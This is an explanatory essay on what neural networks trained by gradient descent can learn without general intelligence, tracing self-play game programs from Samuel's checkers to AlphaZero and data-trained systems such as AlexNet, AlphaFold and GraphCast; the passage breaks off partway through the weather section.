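# What gradient training can learn without general intelligence, and whether economic impact would tell narrow AI from general AI

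## What the question means

A computer program can play the board game Go better than any human and be unable to do anything else. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, it could not have played draughts, booked a train or read a newspaper. Plaat (2026) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that specialists had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. Many people had considered skill at Go a hallmark of human intelligence, but AlphaGo had none of the other abilities that usually come with intelligence in a person.

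The surprise comes from an inference that works well for people, which is that someone who excels at one demanding subject tends to do well at others. The psychologist Charles Spearman, for example, found a correlation of 0.67 between students' scores in French and English, according to *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. Plaat points out that people apply the same inference to machines, so when a device does something only a very clever person could do, they expect it to be clever elsewhere. Past AI systems give little support to that expectation. The AI researcher Richard Ngo reviewed several of them in September 2021, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. The algorithm that mastered chess was of almost no use for practical tasks, and the systems that beat people at Go and the video games StarCraft and Dota, or that predicted how proteins fold,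 came nowhere near working outside their own fields.

Ngo wrote this during a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of the dangers of advanced AI (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). The debate covered two questions. The first is which skills a system can learn from plentiful examples without anything like a person's general intelligence. The second is whether we could tell from the size of AI's effect on the economy if the AI behind it was specialised or general. The answers to both depend on how the training works.

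### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it. It converts an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The calculation runs through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that arrive from the layer below by a set of weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, unit j outputs

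o_j = σ(Σ_i x_i · w_ij)

where the x_i are the incoming numbers, the w_ij are the weights and σ is the fixed function. The weights of the whole network, written together as θ, are its parameters. They start as small random numbers, and the first outputs are therefore nonsense.

Gradient descent improves the weights by repeated small corrections. In the basic case each example is a pair, an input x and the right answer z. The network turns x into an output y, and an error function measures how far y lies from z. For numerical answers a common choice is the mean squared error, the average of (z − y)² over the examples. The computer then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Every weight now moves a little way against its slope:

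θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here L is the error, ∇L is its gradient and η is a step size that the engineer chooses.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, the right answer is 10, and w starts at 3. The output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error at this point is −16, so the error falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 3.8 and the error drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 4.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps move w towards 5, where the error is zero. Large networks are trained the same way with billions of weights, and at each step the computer usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the examples.

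This routine requires a measurable error and enough examples, whether the subject is cats, Go or something else. The method is therefore broad, but each program it produces can be narrow. Plaat notes that deep networks work well in many domains but that engineers typically have to retrain them for each one. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws the same contrast using AlphaGo. A variant of its algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games, but still could not fetch milk from a shop.

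### Where the examples come from

Recorded data is the most familiar source of training data. People have left behind labelled photographs, transcribed speech, the games of chess masters and a huge amount of text. Someone has to label the photographs, but text mostly needs no labelling because the next word of any passage can serve as the right answer for the words before it. What a network can learn this way depends on what people happened to record, and some skills have left almost no record.

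Self-play needs no existing record, because the system generates its own examples by playing against copies of itself, and the results of those games guide the next round of training. This works where engineers have a simulator, a program that reproduces a domain well enough for a system to practise in it at little expense. Engineers can simulate a board game perfectly because a short program can determine which moves are legal and who has won. Plaat contrasts games with preparing a meal or falling in love, where the goals and rules are mostly implicit. Engineers could build a simulator of a kitchen, but they would have to guess which details matter, and the system may learn just as readily from the details they get wrong.

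An automatic checker is a program that decides, without a human, whether an answer is right. A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A test suite runs a piece of software and compares the results with the expected ones. A checker is useful because it doesn't need to be able to find the answer, and a proof that takes years to discover may take seconds to check. In the first of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that automatic checking is one reason theorem-proving is easier to train than science, where people have to read and judge the solutions.

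Games and checkers often supply only a verdict. The system lost the game, or the program failed its tests, and nobody has marked the step where things went wrong. Reinforcement learning is the method for training on verdicts of this kind. The system takes an action, its environment returns a new situation and a reward, and training makes the actions that led to better results more likely. In the simplest version the computer lets the system finish a whole attempt, notes the total reward R, and then adjusts the weights in the direction

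R · ∇ log π(a|s)

for every action a that the system took in a situation s, where π(a|s) is the probability that the network had given to that action. A good result raises those probabilities and a bad one, with a negative R, lowers them. The adjustment is still a small step along a gradient, with the reward in the place of the label.

This is an inefficient way to learn. A game of Go can last a couple of hundred moves, and the only feedback is the final result, so a win reinforces the winner's blunders along with its good moves. The good moves stand out only over a great many games. But the system can learn things that no human record contains, because it can try moves that no person has played and keep the ones that win.

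A skill's sample cost is the number of examples needed to learn it multiplied by the price of each. If a simulated game costs a hundredth of a cent, a million games cost a hundred dollars. Having beginners perform a million surgical operations to see what happens is out of the question at any price. Sample cost has little to do with how difficult people find a skill. This largely explains the puzzle of the Go program, since Go is very hard for people but machines can practise it very cheaply.

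### When the examples run out

Engineers commonly train a network on about nine tenths of their data and test it on the rest. A network that scores about as well on both parts has generalised, while one that does much worse on the unseen part has merely memorised. Strong Go programs pass a test like this by a wide margin, so they generalise very well within Go. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to store, so the programs must constantly deal with positions that never came up in training.

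The unseen tenth, however, comes from the same source as the rest, so an ordinary test of this sort does not measure how a system handles distribution shift, a difference between the situations in its training and those it meets in use. If Anyone Builds It gives an everyday example. Two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well drive her own routes faster, but she would have much more trouble than Beth reaching an unfamiliar address without directions. Anyone who had timed only the usual trips would have picked Alice as the better navigator.

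Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on roughly this test for whether a system has learned only surface patterns: give it a case slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. The test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what was in the data, which is rarely simple when the training set is as large as a good part of the internet.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the disputed core

A narrow AI is competent only in or near the domains it was trained on. The term describes range rather than skill level, so a narrow system may be far better than any person at its one task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) includes chess programs and self-driving car software among its examples. The best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car shown a chessboard could not make a legal move.

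General AI is harder to define. In an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo described it as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence that humans also have. He added that this definition was not very precise, and it relies on a property that nobody can yet describe. *If Anyone Builds It* takes a more practical approach, judging a system by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows. On that approach, a general AI is a system that can become competent in unfamiliar domains with roughly as much experience as a person would need.

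The definition's clause about resources matters because a narrow method could learn every board game in the world, given millions of practice games for each, and a person who picks up a new one in an afternoon would still be doing something different. The definition also makes generality a matter of degree and separates general AI from human-level AI. According to *General intelligence*, a machine might learn across as many domains as a person and still be less capable overall, partly because evolution also gave people specialized abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another.

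Some writers think this breadth comes from a single general-intelligence core, common machinery that lets humans, but not chimpanzees, master many unrelated domains. The argument starts by comparing species. Bees instinctively build hives and beavers instinctively build dams, while humans can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors never faced natural selection for building skyscrapers. *General intelligence* concludes that human brains have some set of factors, missing from chimpanzee brains, that together let us learn domains for which we have no instincts. It leaves open how many factors there are. The core differs from IQ, which measures differences among people, all of whom would have the core.

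Whether a core exists is disputed. Ngo thought it unlikely that the algorithm behind human thinking had changed in any major way since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea of general intelligence as a single capacity. They define it as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they argue that there is no neutral way to weigh those goals and environments against each other. A system might score 3.56 under one scoring model and get a very different number under another that is just as plausible. They also draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that humans come prepared for a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose one.

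The point about scoring is a strong argument against ranking all minds on a single scale, but a weaker one against the idea of a core. Two minds could share machinery that helps with hundreds of tasks and still have no common scale on which to compare them. Gardner's claim bears more directly on whether there is a core, but it does not explain the gap between people and chimpanzees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's practical warning is more convincing, and it holds whether or not there is a core. They warn that a foolish mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a brilliant result on one kind of task does not prove that it has any.

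### The two questions

More exactly, the question about training is which skills gradient descent can produce in a network that has no general-intelligence core. Go is one such skill, and in 2021 Ngo described it as common ground with Yudkowsky that such training yields some capabilities without much general intelligence. They disagreed about how many, and in particular about whether these include scientific research and the invention of radically new technology. Both thought mathematics was more likely to be among them than science. A reader who does not believe in a core can put much the same question in terms of how far a trained skill generalizes beyond its examples, and how many examples that takes.

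World output, or world GDP, is the market value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Growth figures are corrected for inflation. Productivity is output per hour of work. Both measures are attractive as tests of AI because nobody designed them with AI in mind, and because an economy includes a vast number of different tasks, many of them unlike those in any training set. A system that could do only a few of those tasks might have little effect on total output, however well it did them. But output can distinguish narrow from general AI only if the two would affect it differently, and if the difference would appear early enough to be useful.

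The two questions came up in the same session of the 2021 exchange, and the answer to each limits the answer to the other. The more skills training can produce without a core of general intelligence, the more of the economy narrow AI could change, and the less we could infer from a jump in output about the kind of AI that caused it.

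## Board games learned by self-play, 1959 to 2017

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the first serious program to learn a game by playing itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program played checkers better than he did.

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and worked backwards, choosing the move with the highest score on its own turns and the one with the lowest on its opponent's. Nearly every strong board-game program for the next half century used this rule, called minimax. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many moves each side had available. To learn the weights, the program compared the score it had given a position with the score that looking ahead gave a move later, then adjusted the weights to bring the earlier score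 closer to the later one. A copy of the program called Alpha made these adjustments during play, while its opponent, a copy called Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights.

After 28 games of this, people who played the program described it as better than average. It stopped improving well short of mastery, and Samuel's sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that an improved version still could not outplay the masters. Samuel wrote the list of 38 features from which the program chose, and he found no satisfactory way to have it invent its own. He also fixed the weight on having more pieces than the opponent, because the program would have learned to lose if that weight had the wrong sign.

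Samuel knowingly chose a narrow method. He thought that a randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that engineers could build in 1959 were far too small. His own approach worked, but it needed new programming for every new task.

### TD-Gammon

Thirty years later Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tried a neural network on backgammon, in which two players race their pieces around a board according to the roll of dice. Each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so a program that looks even a few turns ahead faces too many positions to examine. It has to judge positions with little lookahead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned to do this by playing against itself.

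The method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each prediction by means of the next one. At every step t the network estimates the result of the game, Y_t. Once a move has been made, it produces a new estimate, Y_(t+1), and the program changes the weights w by

w_(t+1) − w_t = α · (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) · Σ_(k=1..t) λ^(t−k) · ∇Y_k

Here α is the step size and ∇Y_k measures how the estimate at step k changes with each weight. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction earlier estimates receive. Suppose the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.50 and then, one move later, at 0.60. The earlier estimate was probably too low, by about 0.10. With λ at 0.7, the estimate just before the change receives the full correction, the one before it receives 0.7 of the correction, and the one before that receives 0.49. At the end of the game, the real result replaces Y_(t+1). Over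 many games, these results improve the estimates first for the last positions, where prediction is easy, and then for positions closer to the opening.

Tesauro started his networks with random weights and gave them only the positions of the pieces. Their early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. They learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces, within a few thousand games, and subtler ideas after tens of thousands. His best network of this kind trained on 200,000 games and played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used features he had designed.

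TD-Gammon reached master level only when Gerald Tesauro also gave the network hand-made features. In late 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games to three leading players. A later version, which also looked two steps ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. That version trained on 1.5 million self-play games, according to *TD-Gammon*, an online encyclopedia entry. TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For 30 years experts had answered certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point. The move almost vanished from tournaments after TD-Gammon rated it poorly.

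### How much of the success was backgammon?

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that much of the success of Tesauro's TD-Gammon came from the nature of backgammon itself. They kept self-play but used neither temporal-difference learning nor gradient descent. Their network had 3,980 weights, all initially zero. In each round, the computer added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two played a few games with the same dice. If the challenger won convincingly, the champion's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 to 45 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences.

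Three features of backgammon help explain why such a crude method worked. In a game without chance, two copies of a program can keep repeating a few kinds of game and never learn the rest, but dice push them into new positions. A backgammon game also ends eventually even between players who move at random, so there is always a result to learn from. Pollack and Blair also pointed out that the outcome stays open for a long time. In their network's games, each side's chance of winning mostly stayed between 15 and 85 per cent until the opposing pieces had passed one another. Almost any move could therefore matter, whereas in many other domains an early blunder makes everything after it uninformative.

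Tesauro (1998) disputed the comparison in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, where he tested his old networks against Pubeval too. The one closest in size to the co-evolved network won 56 per cent of its games. He put the gap between the two networks at 400 to 550 tournament rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that the network trained by random mutation had learned only a weighted sum of simple features, and not how one feature changes the value of another.

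This refutes the claim that the two methods did equally well. The argument about the game still holds in a weaker form, and other experiments support it. NeuroChess, which applied temporal-difference learning to chess with 175 hand-made features, won 13 per cent of its games against an ordinary chess program. Tesauro had himself attributed his success partly to the dice and to the fact that games always end, and he expected that games without chance would need an artificial source of variety.

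### Why Go held out

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was in outline a far faster version of Samuel's design. It used minimax search with a scoring function that experts had tuned by hand. After that match, according to Plaat, researchers turned to Go as the new test, and the methods that had worked for chess failed there.

Go is harder for computers than chess partly because it has more legal moves, about 250 in a typical position compared with perhaps 35 in chess. Looking six moves ahead means examining 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions in chess and 250^6, or 240 trillion, in Go. At 70 million positions a second, the speed of a leading chess program in 2017, the chess search would take 26 seconds and the Go search 40 days. Programs can skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move, which greatly reduces both figures, but Go is still much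 harder to search.

The other obstacle was judging who was winning. Counting pieces gives a fair first guess in chess, but in Go every stone is alike, and whether a group survives can depend on stones across the board. Programmers never found a quick formula that judged Go positions well.

In 2006, a method called Monte Carlo tree search avoided the need for a formula for judging positions. Instead, it played many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and averaged the results. Programs improved sharply, then stalled at the level of a strong amateur. Plaat recalls that most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and that several unsuccessful Master's theses seemed to support this view.

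### How the AlphaGo programs learned

AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks, which DeepMind trained first on millions of moves by human experts and then by self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and the rules and trained without human games. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a version called AlphaZero.

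AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs. For a position s it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The probabilities suggest which moves deserve attention, and v does the work of the old scoring function.

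Before each move the program checks these first impressions with a tree search, which in AlphaZero's training consisted of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and runs down through positions that the search has already visited. At each of them it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, P(s,a) is the probability the network gives the move, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum under the root is the total number of tries for all moves from s, and the constant c_puct sets the balance between exploring and repeating moves that look good. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. The program then passes that value back up the path and updates the averages, changing the sign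 at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 16 simulations the search has tried them 9, 6 and 1 times, with average values of 0.05, 0.20 and −0.10. Let c_puct be 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are:

- A: 0.05 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.25
- B: 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/7 = 0.37
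- C: −0.10 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.30

The next simulation goes to B. A, which the network initially ranked first, has dropped to last place because the positions beyond it were poor. C looks bad, but after only one try. If the averages stayed the same, the search would follow B three times in a row and then try C again.

Suppose that after all 800 simulations the counts stand at 240, 480 and 80. Divided by the total they become the search probabilities π = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The program picks its move at random in these proportions, plays on against itself to the end, and records the result z. Each position of the game then becomes a training example with two right answers, π for the moves and z for the result. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

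l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. To calculate the middle term, −πᵀ log p, the computer multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This term is smallest when p matches π. The last term, the sum of the squared weights times a small constant c, discourages large weights and so discourages the network from memorising particular positions.

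In the example, if the network predicted v = 0.1 and the player won, so that z = 1, the first term is 0.9² = 0.81. The second is 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 1.09. Without the weights term, the loss is 1.90. A training step might move v to 0.2 and the probabilities to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, which would reduce the loss to 0.64 + 1.01 = 1.65. The second term can't fall below about 0.90 here, its value when p equals π.

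This method differs from learning on wins and losses alone because it also trains the network towards the target π. The search explores what follows from each move, so π is usually better than the p it started from. Training moves p closer to π, and the next search starts from the improved p. The network can therefore improve without training on games by stronger players.

### What it cost

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games against itself over a couple of days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train each network. They trained a separate network from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go.

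| | Self-play games | Training time | Overtook | 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

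Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs of the older, minimax kind. The size of the chess victory is in some doubt because Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which is little for a program that examines 70 million of them a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second. The Go opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and DeepMind had trained a stronger version for far longer. Even with these reservations, one procedure reached at least the level of the best specialised programs in three different games within a day or so.

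The speed comes from the hardware. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 every second. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish with some 180,000, which is more serious games than any professional plays. By that measure AlphaGo Zero used about 27 lifetimes of games, and AlphaZero used 115 in Go and 240 in chess. Tesauro's 200,000 games come to roughly one lifetime. Samuel, in a footnote about how much more practice his program needed for a good middle game, guessed that it would take the machine less time than a master spends on becoming a master. By 2017 machine learning produced far stronger players than before, but it needed many more games than a person does.

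### What makes a board game learnable

That waste did no harm because the games were so easy to generate. In 1959, Samuel had already listed conditions an activity must meet for a machine to learn it, including a definite goal and definite, known rules. He added that many economically important problems have no such rules. AlphaZero uses exact rules as a perfect simulator and to generate the positions its search explores.

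Tesauro contrasted games with robots and financial trading. A computer can generate as much experience as it needs by playing a game, while a trader has only the fixed record of what the market did.

The AlphaZero team had to add variety and make sure games ended, both of which backgammon's rules provide. They added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, the artificial variety that Tesauro had thought necessary. They also stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and scored them as draws.

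Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Pollack and Blair tested this by training networks against fixed opponents and against their current selves. Networks facing a weak opponent learned quickly at first, then slowed once they were winning most of their games. Networks facing a strong opponent hardly learned at all, because a player who always loses gets no information about which moves were better. Networks playing themselves did better than either, since their chance of winning stayed near a half as they improved.

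### Why practising against oneself is safe

An opponent that shares all your blind spots sounds like a poor teacher. In chess, Go and other two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, known as zero-sum games, there is a mathematical reason why the method still aims at the right thing. Every position s has a value under perfect play by both sides. At the end of the game this is the result, and everywhere else it is

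v*(s) = max_a [ −v*(s_a) ]

where s_a is the position after move a and the minus sign appears because the turn has passed to the opponent. Samuel's minimax rule is the same calculation, cut short after a few moves.

Suppose a player can choose A or B. After A, the opponent has one reply that loses and one that wins. After B, every reply leads to a draw. A program that practised only against an opponent that always chose the losing reply would learn to play A and predict a win. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program that improves too. Sooner or later the copy finds the winning reply, A begins to lose, and training shifts towards B. The value of the position is 0, meaning a draw, and a player who chooses B draws against any opponent, including opponents unlike any it has played.

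If self-play in a two-player zero-sum game reaches a point where neither copy could do better by changing its strategy, each is playing a minimax strategy. Such a strategy has zero exploitability, meaning its expected result does not fall even against an opponent who knows it and plays the best reply. A stranger's mistakes can only help it. This does not hold when there are more than two players or when players can gain by cooperating, because a habit that works with a player's own copies may then be useless with anyone else.

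The argument concerns the target of self-play, which a program may not reach. Simple self-play can cycle, as when rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. Pollack and Blair noted that suitable forms of self-play provably converge on optimal play in zero-sum games, but no such proof covers a large neural network trained on a tiny fraction of all positions. Strong Go programs later lost to odd strategies that had rarely come up in their training.

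### What people concluded in 2017

Silver and Hassabis (2017), writing for DeepMind, presented AlphaGo Zero as a step away from specialist systems that rely on human expertise and data, and towards algorithms that could work without either in the most challenging domains. The computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning could far outperform AI built on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). In his October 2017 essay "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Eliezer Yudkowsky was struck that DeepMind had made its program stronger while making it simpler. He counted this as evidence that a few general ideas, rather than many specialised parts, could take AI a long way.

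Robin Hanson, the economist he had been arguing with about this for years, replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that a limited number of such tools had never brought anything like human-level general AI within reach. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, had made a more technical case in May 2017, before AlphaGo Zero appeared. He listed features that made Go convenient for AI, including a perfect simulator, short games and a clear result, and described AlphaGo as a narrow system.

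The AlphaZero experiments can be read as evidence of either general or narrow AI. Researchers adapted the training procedure from Go to chess with few changes, and the result overtook chess programs that had taken people decades to develop. But they still had to supply the rules of each game and train a new network from random weights, so nothing learned in 44 million games of chess carried over to shogi.

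## Skills learned from recorded data, 2012 to 2024

AlphaZero generated its own training examples and could always generate more. Most subjects don't allow this. Nobody can rerun last Tuesday's weather with a slightly different wind, and no short program can work out how a protein will fold. In such fields, people have records of what happened. A network trained on a record predicts one part of it from another, and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the error. The network never acts, so it never sees the consequences of an action.

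### Photographs, 2012

This way of learning took over computer vision after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet competition with a network now known as AlexNet. The training record held about 1.2 million photographs, which online workers had sorted into 1,000 categories such as "leopard" and "container ship". For each photograph x the network gave every category a probability, and training reduced

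−log p(correct category | x)

If the network gave "leopard" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph of a leopard, its error was 1.61, and at 0.9 the error was 0.11. Training reduced this error without anyone having to describe spots or whiskers.

The competition allowed five guesses per photograph. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. AlexNet did well partly because it applied the same small filters all over the image, so it did not have to learn separately what a leopard looks like in each corner. By 2015 newer networks missed less than 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a person who had practised on the categories. Many later systems learn from images and text together.

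### What a smaller error costs

The obvious way to improve such a network is to collect more examples. In 2017 a team at Baidu led by Joel Hestness measured how much that helps in translation, speech recognition, image classification and the modelling of language. Over a wide range of dataset sizes N, the error followed a power law:

E(N) = a · N^(−α)

The constants a and α depend on the task and the network, and researchers have to measure them. To halve the error, the dataset must grow from N₁ to N₂ such that (N₂/N₁)^(−α) = 1/2, which gives

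N₂/N₁ = 2^(1/α)

If a network's error is proportional to n^−α, where n is the number of training examples, halving the error takes four times the data when α = 0.5 and about 1,000 times (2^10) when α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, ten times the data cuts the error by only about a fifth. Suppose a network with α = 0.1 makes 20 per cent errors after training on a million labelled photographs, at one cent a label. Those labels cost $10,000. Getting to 10 per cent takes about a billion photographs and $10 million, and getting to 5 per cent takes about a trillion photographs and $10 billion.

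In practice, mistakes in the labels also keep the error above some minimum, however much data is added. The law covers only the effect of adding examples from the same source. Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning whether the data include a given skill at all. A billion more photographs of animals would not teach a network to read X-rays.

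So when α is small, a fixed set of recorded data soon yields little further improvement unless researchers find a better way to use it. The method's best-known success came from a field with little recorded data.

### Protein structure, 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), experiments had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, while biologists knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. Decades of experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

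DeepMind used the 100,000 known structures as the correct answers when training AlphaFold 2. The sequences without known structures were also useful, because they show which amino acids tend to change together as proteins evolve. Suppose the amino acid at position 12 of a chain carries a positive charge and touches a negatively charged one at position 80. A mutation that flips the charge at 12 will often spoil the protein unless another mutation flips the charge at 80. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A researcher who lines up versions of the protein from many species can infer that the two positions touch without knowing the protein's shape.

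Evolution's record of working proteins is large because every living organism carries proteins that work well enough to keep it alive. Mutation has produced variants for billions of years, the bad ones have mostly died out, and sequencing machines can read the survivors cheaply. One of the databases that Jumper and colleagues used holds 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Many came from genetic material in environmental samples, a source that the biologist Martin Steinegger had suggested to DeepMind, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

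For a new protein, AlphaFold 2 first searches these databases for related sequences and aligns them. The network then maintains two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and passes information back and forth between them through 48 blocks of layers. The designers built a geometric constraint into these blocks. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both amino acids to a third. A final module converts the tables into atom positions, and the program feeds its output back into the network for further passes.

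The main training target compares predicted and true positions from many points of view:

error = average over k and i of min(c, ‖x_ik − x*_ik‖)

Here x_ik is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, x*_ik is the true position, and c caps the penalty for any one atom. Rotating the whole protein does not change this sum, so the network does not need to learn a particular orientation. Jumper and colleagues also hid some amino acids in the aligned sequences and trained the network to fill them in, which required no known structures.

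To get more training data, the AlphaFold 2 team had a trained network predict structures for about 356,000 protein sequences whose structures had not been solved. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from those predictions and one quarter from experimentally determined structures.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a competition held every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. On 3,144 later structures with no close relative in the training set, the median was 1.46. Accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and relatives beyond about 100 added little. Some proteins can take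 more than one shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without the alternative shapes still predicted 57 per cent of them correctly, but struggled where the change of shape was large.

AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and handles other molecules as well as proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers of CASP, calls it a modest improvement. At CASP16 in 2024, the best predictions for single proteins were hardly better than in 2022, probably because they already matched experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions for complexes of several proteins still had room to improve. According to the supercomputing centre in Tianjin, a team from the centre and Nankai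 University took several first places at the next round, in Rome in late 2026, with a system that runs multiple prediction programs and selects among their answers. The news agency Xinhua reported the centre's account in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026).

### Weather, 2022

Conventional weather forecasting solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. More computing power improves the forecasts, but the archive of past weather does not improve them directly. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a network on that archive.

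Lam and colleagues used data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis runs old observations through a modern forecasting model to fill the gaps between weather stations and satellites and give a complete picture of the atmosphere at regular intervals. At four pictures a day, those years provide only about 57,000 pictures, but each contains 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for about a million points on the globe, or 236 million numbers in all.

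GraphCast takes the present weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the present and repeats the step until it reaches ten days. The training error was the squared difference between forecast and reanalysis, averaged over places, quantities and steps. Lam and colleagues first trained the network on one-step forecasts and gradually increased the length to twelve steps, or three days, so that it also learned to limit the errors that build up when it runs on its own output.

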